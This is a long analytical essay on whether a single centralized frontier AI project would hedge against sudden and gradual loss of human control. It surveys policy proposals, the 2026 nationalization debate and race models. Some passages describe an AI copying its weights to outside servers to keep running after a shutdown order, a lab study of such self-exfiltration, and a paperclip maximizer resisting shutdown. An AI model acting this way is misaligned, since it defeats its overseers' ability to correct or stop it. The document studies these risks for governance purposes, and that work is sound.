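# Centralizing frontier AI development as a hedge against sudden and gradual loss of control

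## Sudden and gradual loss of control, and what a hedge against both must do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Several companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, compete to build them. Some people propose to replace these companies with a centralized project, a single organization that does all frontier AI development within a country, an alliance or the world, with everyone else barred from it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The commission wanted to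 win the race to AGI, but other advocates of a single project want to end the race because they fear that rival developers in a hurry will build systems nobody can control.

People could lose control suddenly, within a week, or gradually, over twenty years in which no week looks especially bad. A remedy for sudden loss of control might do nothing about gradual loss, or might make it worse.

The top of the field was crowded in late 2026. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 proprietary models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year to that point. The lead changed hands quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of model ability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable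 came out, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In China, Alibaba and Baidu also released new models that season. Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026) describes how Amazon and Microsoft, long known in AI mainly for selling computing, now build their own models. A project confined to the United States would have to absorb at least four rival companies, and Alibaba and Baidu would still be developing models outside it.

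### What it means to lose control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems that shape important outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat the loss as necessarily irreversible, and that definitions differ on whether it requires a machine smarter than people. The playbook sorts cases by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the standard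 example. Deviations are too minor to justify merging an industry, so the argument over centralizing concerns bounded and strict loss of control.

Sudden loss of control comes through one identifiable event or a short chain of events. For example, an AI system might copy its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from its developer's data center to rented servers abroad and keep running there after staff order a shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study of part of this scenario, in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. The report also notes that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and judges that existing systems lacked the abilities loss of control would require. That judgment dates from February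 2026 and predates all the models named above.

Gradual loss of control comes through many small delegations to AI, none of them decisive, that together become hard to reverse. A manufacturer might let an AI system choose its suppliers and, when the results are good, let it screen job applicants and then plan investments. Managers could at first take back any one of these tasks. After ten years, though, the people who knew how to do them would have left and every competitor would work the same way, so a firm that returned to human judgment would lose money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the same thing could happen across economies, cultures and states until the loss of human influence is effectively irreversible. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% within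 months of starting to work with it. This is a loss of skill in one profession, far short of a loss of control, but lost skill is one reason a delegation becomes hard to undo.

Many writers instead distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people stop exercising it. This distinction is about who brings the loss about, not how fast it happens. Active loss could be gradual if an AI system undermined its overseers over many years, and passive loss could be sudden if a government handed over its air defenses in an afternoon. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) accordingly lists speed as a separate dimension.

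A loss of control is hard to classify as sudden or gradual when a slow build-up ends abruptly. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger might be a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. For example, a country's grid operators, banks and hospitals might give AI systems more authority every year, and then one night a fault spreads through all of them. One way to classify this loss is to ask whether people could still have withdrawn that authority the day before without intolerable disruption. If so, they lost control that night, however long the exposure took to grow. If not, they had already lost control before the fault revealed it.

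### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives the best-known version of the distinction. On the *decisive* hypothesis, AI causes human extinction or unrecoverable decline through an abrupt, large-scale event. Her example is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment popularized by Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips resists being shut down and seizes resources, because both help it make more paperclips. The danger comes from a single source and reaches every part of society, and each gain in resources makes the next gain easier.

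On the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, years of AI-made disinformation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and job losses have worn down trust and stability. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. The blackout does so much harm because the world is already weakened. Fragile markets crash, rumors spread, and governments busy with their own crises fail to coordinate.

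Her terms describe routes to catastrophe, which is not quite the same as loss of control. In the 2040 story, people might still be able to switch off any particular AI system while their society falls apart. Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the reverse. Without any crash, output could grow and most people could live comfortably while gradually losing nearly all say over what the economy produces.

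Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord hold the decisive view. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Joe Carlsmith, Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Kokotajlo among the writers whose scenarios depend on a rapid takeover. The main proponents of the slower route are Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. Kasirzadeh claims only that the accumulative hypothesis is no less plausible than the decisive one, so the two camps disagree less than this division suggests.

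Jedlička himself thinks the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as written. He argues that in these scenarios each harm feeds the next, while hardly anyone strikes, votes, sabotages or legislates in response. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that companies profiting from automation would use their wealth to shape politics and culture, which would weaken the institutions through which people might push back. Jedlička's objection is still a reason to doubt that loss of control would be smooth and unopposed. But he expects serious social conflict, and his argument doesn't show that the people resisting would win.

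Kasirzadeh draws different policies from the two hypotheses. She writes that decisive risks call for centralized control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring, strict development protocols and coordinated emergency response. Accumulative risks, in her view, call for many oversight bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. She would combine the two, but her centralized layer consists of oversight. One authority can monitor ten developers, so her argument does not give a reason to have only one, even if the decisive hypothesis is correct.

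### Why the evidence does not pick a scenario

Researchers cannot say which danger is coming, sudden or gradual loss of control, so policy cannot simply aim at one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that would help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. It assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced a result that would carry over to real use. The overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence rather than a probability. The two available studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. The paper rated the evidence on situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested)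 as leaning against, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models now show it fairly reliably in experiments.

Uuk and colleagues looked only at active loss of control, in systems released up to mid-2025. There is even less evidence on gradual loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the idea that individual losses of autonomy could add up to society-wide effects highly speculative, and says that methods for detecting such effects are lacking. Someone who knows the literature well could therefore defend putting the chance of the sudden scenario at either 20% or 80%.

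### What counts as a hedge

That kind of disagreement makes a hedge attractive. A hedge lowers risk in each of several possible scenarios when nobody knows which will occur, even if it is the best measure in none. Here, a measure is a hedge if it lowers risk in both the sudden and the gradual scenario, compared with leaving things as they are. A bet lowers risk in one scenario and raises it in the other, so whether to take it depends on how likely each scenario is. The best policy for one scenario is the one that lowers risk most in that scenario, and it may be a hedge, a bet or neither.

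This definition of a hedge is stricter than the everyday financial one. People call fire insurance a hedge even though it leaves the buyer slightly poorer in a year without a fire. Here, a hedge may cost money or delay useful products, but it may not add to the risk in either world. A measure that cut risk by 10 percentage points in one world and added a tenth of a point in the other would fail this test, but it would still be a very good bet.

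The following numbers are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. Suppose that centralizing frontier AI cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in the sudden world, because one project can stop quickly, and adds 5 points in the gradual world, because one supplier spreads the same AI through every institution. Let *p* be the probability of the sudden world and 1 − *p* that of the gradual one. The expected change in risk is

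−10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 15*p*.

This is negative, meaning that centralizing is worthwhile, only when *p* is above one third. On these numbers, someone who puts *p* at 20% should oppose a single project, and someone who puts it at 80% should support one.

The project's owners might also misuse their position, for example by making themselves impossible to remove. If this adds *m* points of risk in both worlds, centralizing lowers total risk only when *p* is above (5 + *m*)/15. With *m* at 4, the threshold rises from 33% to 60%. With *m* at 10, it reaches 100%, and centralizing never lowers total risk, because the risk of misuse cancels the whole benefit even in the world where centralizing helps most.

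| Measure (invented numbers) | Expected change in risk if *p* = 20% | If *p* = 50% | If *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project, no added misrule | +2 points | −2.5 points | −7 points |
| One project, 4 points of added misrule | +6 points | +1.5 points | −3 points |
| A hedge that cuts risk by 4 points in the sudden world and 3 in the gradual world | −3.2 points | −3.5 points | −3.8 points |

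When *p* is 80%, an honestly run project does almost twice as well as the hedge in the last row. The hedge is still attractive because people who disagree about *p* can all accept it.

The calculation assumes that a point of misrule risk is as bad as a point of loss-of-control risk. Counting misrule as half as bad halves *m* and lowers the threshold from 60% to 47%. The calculation also leaves out the hard case, where a single project might let a danger build up faster but be better placed to stop the final event. And *m* has to measure *added* risk, because competing companies can end in misrule too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of bad lock-in, which includes outcomes such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium with lightly regulated companies and high with a US national project. It rates the risk of losing control as high in both cases.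 These are the judgments of two researchers at an institute that favors halting frontier development, but if they are right, a national project raises the risk of misrule without visibly reducing the risk of losing control, which it was meant to reduce.

The values above are invented, and whether centralization would hedge against both kinds of loss of control depends on the real ones. The 10 points in the sudden world assume that a single project would relieve the pressure to race, which tempts developers to cut safety work because a rival may get ahead, and that it could halt more easily in an emergency than several companies could. The 5 points in the gradual world would have to change sign, so the project would need to slow the erosion of oversight. That would be hard to achieve by changing who builds AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025)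 argues that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control lies downstream, in how society adopts AI. The project must also create no new danger as large as the ones it removes, whether a failure that nobody outside it could correct or owners whom courts and voters could no longer check.

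## Proposals for a single AI project and how they differ

People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" or a "CERN for AI" can mean very different things. Some want a government to spend more money with the companies that already lead the field. Others want to outlaw the training of large models everywhere on Earth except in one guarded laboratory. Four questions help to tell the plans apart:

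1. Who owns the project: companies, one government, several governments, or some mixture?
2. Who may join, and do those who join get a vote?
3. Which stages does the project monopolize? Training produces a model, and deployment puts it to use. A project could control one and leave the other to the market.
4. May anyone else still do frontier work?

The fourth question, whether other developers may continue, matters most for a hedge against loss of control. If they may, the new project adds a large public laboratory to the competition.

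### Why a "CERN for AI" is usually not a monopoly

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains why people compare a joint AI project to it. Particle accelerators became too expensive for single universities and then for small countries, so governments pooled their money and built one together. Frontier AI is becoming similarly expensive. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a developer could run a training job 10,000 times larger than that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The data center would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and the investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

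Some plans for a "CERN for AI" are for AI research in general, while others are for "AI for good" or safety research. Most would let private developers continue. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) points out that CERN has exclusive control of the world's largest collider. CERN has no rival because nobody else has paid for such a machine, not because a treaty forbids one. Several companies already own the AI equivalent of that collider, so pooling money would not by itself create a monopoly.

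Belfield also doubts the comparison because frontier AI has a great deal of military use. Geopolitical rivals can share CERN or the International Space Station because the work there has little military use. He considers a joint AI project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

### American plans to get to AGI first

In its *Recommendations*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposes a "Manhattan Project-like program" and asks Congress for two things: authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and a "DX rating" for the goods those companies need. DX is the top rating in a system that makes suppliers fill priority government orders before others. Despite its name, the program would not create a monopoly, because the proposal doesn't merge the companies or require anyone to stop developing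 AI.

The proposal was one of 10 recommendations that the commissioners singled out from 32, and Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, noted that they had approved the whole annual report unanimously. They were clear that the goal was to win the race to AGI, but they left the design open. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Martina and Tong (2024), reporting for Reuters, likewise found no specific investment strategy in the proposal.

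A president might still turn such a program into a monopoly without asking Congress for a ban, while leaving the companies formally private. The priority system rests on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a government could use those powers to take up so much of the computing power needed that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model.

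Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something much closer to a merger. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his manifesto *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The manifesto came out five months before the commission's report, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national project, credits it with bringing the idea to the mainstream.

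Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the big cloud providers. The government would not need to own the companies, which would be defense contractors in roughly the way Boeing and Lockheed Martin are. Allied democracies would join an inner circle modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. The government would keep control of military uses, while civilian uses would return to private firms once the danger had passed, much as Boeing went from building bombers to selling the 707.

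His reasons concern both safety and winning. He thinks private companies cannot keep Chinese spies from stealing their model weights, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also fears that competing companies would rush through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems automate AI research and improve very quickly. A merged project could use part of its lead to work on safety, but only if it were well ahead.

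Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He argues that the project is coming and that people can only influence when it starts and how well it runs. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* answers that governments rely on electricity, steel, computing and the internet for their military power but never nationalized them on the scale of such a project, and remain customers, often not the largest. This is a good reply to the claim of inevitability but a weaker one to the argument from theft, because an AI model can be stolen by copying a file and a steel industry can't.

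### One project to train, many companies to sell

A narrower proposal would give one project a monopoly on pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from an enormous body of data. The project would check its models for catastrophic dangers, then pass them to more than five competing companies. Those companies would adapt the models to particular tasks, build products around them, test them for each use and sell access.

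The attraction is that the project would have few ways to exploit its position. It could not charge the public monopoly prices or steer the technology toward its own profit, and it would have no product revenue to spend on lobbying. Western developers would no longer race each other to train the largest model, although a race with China could continue.

The project's work would overlap with the companies', because it would also do some later training to make AI agents that help with its own AI research. Those agents could be the most powerful systems in existence, and they would work inside the project. Supporters of the idea concede that it is still unclear whether outsiders could reliably hold the project to its narrow role. The idea also leaves the first two questions open, since a government, a company or a group of countries could own such a project.

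### A partnership between the United States and its allies

Belfield's own proposal is a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". Its members would be liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and several EU states, together with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. He models it on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin leads, the US government gets first access, and allies receive technology and subcontracts in three tiers according to what they pay. He admits that the program is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

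The partnership would begin as one AI project among several. The governments would first agree on a pilot project, then build a cluster and train one frontier model, and expand if that went well. They would bring in the remaining private and national projects only in the fourth of five phases, perhaps by having chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first and eventually to nobody else. In the fifth phase, they would make agreements with adversaries. A government that joined in the first phase would therefore be funding another competitor, and the partnership would remain one if the later phases never happened.

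Control over deployment would be looser. The partnership could sell access to its models centrally, or send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country, which would adapt them for local use. Belfield compares this with a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under inspection.

He considers giving each member a vote, a veto, or votes in proportion to its contribution, but expects none of these to happen. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the other members. The allies would have power because they could leave, and they supply things the project needs, such as Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chips, and British and Canadian researchers.

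Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven properties. He puts the partnership first on legitimacy, safety, avoidance of racing, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and he does not claim to settle the debate. He wants the partnership to beat China and the resulting lead to give it time for testing, so his safety case depends on winning, much as Aschenbrenner's does.

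### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed plan is the philosopher William MacAskill's research note for Forethought, *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty. He defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise.

He takes his model from Intelsat, the US-led international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that Intelsat was a government-backed business, which suits AGI because people will probably use it mostly for commerce. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was military, and CERN is scientific. Forethought's researchers think AGI is too commercial for the CERN model. Belfield's objection to that model is that AGI is too military, and both objections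 could be right.

Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence closely. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder despite its chip factories, but it could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei". The founders would invite all other countries, including China, and companies worth more than a trillion dollars to join.

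Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would not vote. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, what limits to set on its values (such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person), when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to reject an applicant.

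The founders together hold 67% of the vote, just above the two thirds needed for major decisions, so they could pass any such decision if united. Nobody could pass one against the United States, because everyone else together holds only 48%. But under the draft treaty, the allies could lose their influence through share sales. If companies bought the whole 23% and their non-voting shares dropped out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the consent of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, which would prevent this. The treaty text omits that condition.

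The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would fund much larger training runs than they could afford. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the parts among the founders. MacAskill mentions Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them are needed to recover it and any fewer reveal nothing.

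Members would need the project's approval for any training run outside the project that used 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) or more, which is about 50 times what GPT-4 took, by Belfield's figures. To get approval, a developer would have to accept oversight to verify that its model was not gaining any meaningful ability to automate AI research. With approval, a company might still train a very large model for medicine or weather forecasting. The project could move the threshold as methods improved, since better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

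Countries outside the project that respected the limit and refrained from cyberattacks on members would receive some of the profits, the right to buy access to certain models, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI.

MacAskill wants the monopoly mainly because it would make it possible to pause development. He thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. He also wants to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, and he expects allied governments to insist on checks because each would fear being shut out. To make the plan acceptable to the US government, he gives the allies real influence over only a few decisions. In return, the United States would get shared costs, foreign researchers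 and a secure chip supply. It would also avoid some threats, such as the Netherlands refusing to supply the machines that print advanced chips. MacAskill grants that such threats look far-fetched now but argues that they would look less so if governments believed AGI was close.

He was unsure about the plan from the start and has since become less sure. He originally worried that nobody has governed anything this way before, that bureaucracy might lead to worse decisions, and that the project might concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would. He adds two doubts in a later footnote. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI systems do what people want. Both doubts weaken the main argument for a monopoly. Breathing space is less valuable if events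 move slowly, and there is less work to do in it if companies solve the safety problem in order to sell their products. Forethought has published the work as unfinished and does not currently plan to continue it.

### MAGIC, a monopoly for the whole world

Hausenloy and colleagues go furthest, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud providers to block any training run above 10^24 FLOP outside MAGIC, track advanced chips, and cut off chip exports to countries that refused to comply. The limit is a thousandth of MacAskill's. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as MAGIC's limit, so the rule would have stopped companies from training another model on that scale. Specialized systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue.

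MAGIC's researchers would start from systems about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that match them and are provably safe, rather than try to build the most powerful models as soon as possible. They would move slowly to more capable designs if they succeeded, and stop and wait for a breakthrough if they failed. They would build narrow scientific tools first, check that these posed no danger, and share the results among the members before turning to general-purpose systems.

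Any country could join, and the plan's three proponents hope that the United States and China would lead. A member could take part in the ban and share in the benefits without ever seeing how the most advanced models work. The laboratory would be cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and they would sign strict non-disclosure agreements and could be imprisoned for breaking them.

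The three list several weaknesses. Many independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed laboratory, so they allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. A limit on computing also becomes harder to enforce as models get cheaper to train, and the limit would have to keep falling. They leave aside whether governments would agree. The closest precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed. *Taking control* (2023) describes a second version of MAGIC that relies on a worldwide cap on computing to keep the project itself out of a race.

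| Plan | Owner | Who may join | What it monopolizes | May others do frontier work? | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's program | Private companies with federal contracts | Not specified | Nothing | Yes | Beating China |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Companies in a joint venture with the US government | Allied democracies | Training, and deployment at first | No, if the merger and the foreign agreements hold | Beating China, with time for safety |
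| Pre-training project | Left open | Left open | Pre-training | Only by adapting its models | Ending the race within the West |
| Allied partnership | The US, allies and companies | Allied democracies and companies | Nothing at first, training later | Yes, until the fourth phase | A secure lead, with time for safety |
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments and investors | Any country that accepts the terms | The training of AGI | Above 10^27 FLOP only with approval | Time for safety, and no single country in control |
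| MAGIC | Member states | Any country | The training of advanced AI | No, above 10^24 FLOP | Safety |

### The 2026 argument over nationalization

In 2026 the public argument was mostly about the first question, ownership. It intensified when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had wanted guarantees that nobody would use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the blacklisting, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision on X over the following weekend. Futurism quotes Altman as saying that he had long thought it might be better for a government to build AGI, though this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir,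 warned that an industry that took people's office jobs and also snubbed the military would be nationalized.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which calls AI a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few oligarchs. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% but keeps working on it. He also attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill more than 50 people. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50, which is a hostile reading of a threshold for intervention. More persuasively, he argues that secrecy prevents people outside the companies from knowing whether the warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors. But government ownership would not necessarily let them find out. Aschenbrenner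 notes that the original Manhattan Project was kept secret even from Congress and the vice president.

Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit sharing. He criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public should own half of the large AI companies. Thierer sees competition as a way to discover which ideas work, and fears that officials with a stake in the outcome would pick the winning firms and technologies instead. He would address the risks through general regulation and broad taxes. His argument is strongest for ordinary products, where a bad idea costs its investors money, and weaker for the irreversible mistakes that mainly worry Ackerman.

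Belfield prefers a public-private partnership to outright nationalization, partly because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would bring long legal and political fights. Government ownership also does not determine whether there will be one project. A government could own half of every large AI company and leave them all competing, or own none and forbid all but one to train frontier models.

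No government appears to have adopted any of these plans by December 2026. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, surveyed the field in July and judged outright seizure unlikely in most democracies, but found governments moving toward partial ownership and public computing. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, India was considering a small share in the developer Sarvam AI, and the European Union was raising money for large AI computing centers. Kalash warns that a state which is shareholder, customer and regulator at once may be lenient with the company it partly owns. None of these measures bars other developers from frontier AI, and Ackerman was still calling for nationalization at the end of October. Aschenbrenner's forecast that his project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028 could still come true.

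## Whether merging developers would reduce the pressure to race

Supporters of a single project usually expect it to relieve the pressure to race. Their argument has three premises:

1. Rivalry makes developers less careful than they would otherwise be.
2. A merger removes the rivals.
3. No equally strong rivalry takes their place.

There is decent evidence that rivalry makes developers less careful. But an American merger would exclude China and might provoke it, which weakens the argument that merging developers would reduce the pressure to race.

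### A promise to pause that depended on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, effective February 24, dropped that commitment. Anthropic reasoned that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

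Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them. It doesn't promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

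A company's account of its own motives is weak evidence, and Anthropic (2026) also cited ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that it might be unable to build alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise had an "escape clause" in a footnote. From the second version on, this clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they note that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard then in force.

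So competition weakened a promise about the future that was already conditional. This still supports the claim that rivalry makes developers less careful, because Anthropic, which calls safety central to its work, has put in writing that its willingness to delay depends on its lead. Version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar effect in a laboratory game. Participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. Players risk far less than a company or a government does, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

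### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how rivalry reduces safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

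A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing, and the runner-up's choice determines how much that is:

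1. The leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up is Δ less capable, so to overtake it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. If it overtakes, its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ, the probability that its own AI is safe.
3. If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the runner-up can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking therefore pays only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

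The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1, as Armstrong and colleagues report. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.2. The runner-up could then win by cutting its own safety to 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.1. If it stays behind, the leader has a 20% chance of success, which the runner-up values at 0.5. Its expected payoff is again 0.1, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

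More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the leader is less far ahead. If each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). With enmity at 1, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five. With enmity at 0.5, the figures are 42% and 67%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge.

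They also found an exception when each team knows only its own capability, and capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does. Only weak teams then take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. For enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 6, their formula gives a 2.1% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five. Frontier AI probably lies between the two cases, since companies can test one another's released models but not their unreleased ones.

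### Adding a foreign rival

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention varying it only in a footnote. The following extension lets enmity differ between teams, using invented numbers. Each rival limits how safe the leader can be while still discouraging that rival from overtaking. The leader has to discourage every rival, so its safety level is the lowest of these limits. The relevant enmity is the rival's toward the leader, because the rival decides whether to cut corners to win.

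Suppose that three American laboratories have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and enmity of 0.5 toward one another. A foreign rival has a capability of 0.7 and enmity of 1. The leader can maintain safety of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 against the nearest American laboratory, 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 against the other, and 0.3/1 = 0.3 against the foreign rival. It therefore chooses 0.2.

If the American laboratories merge into a project only as capable as the best of them, the foreign rival becomes the only constraint and safety rises to 0.3. But the merger might alarm the foreign government into starting a crash program. If that program raises the rival's capability to 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and safety falls to 0.1, half of what it was before the merger.

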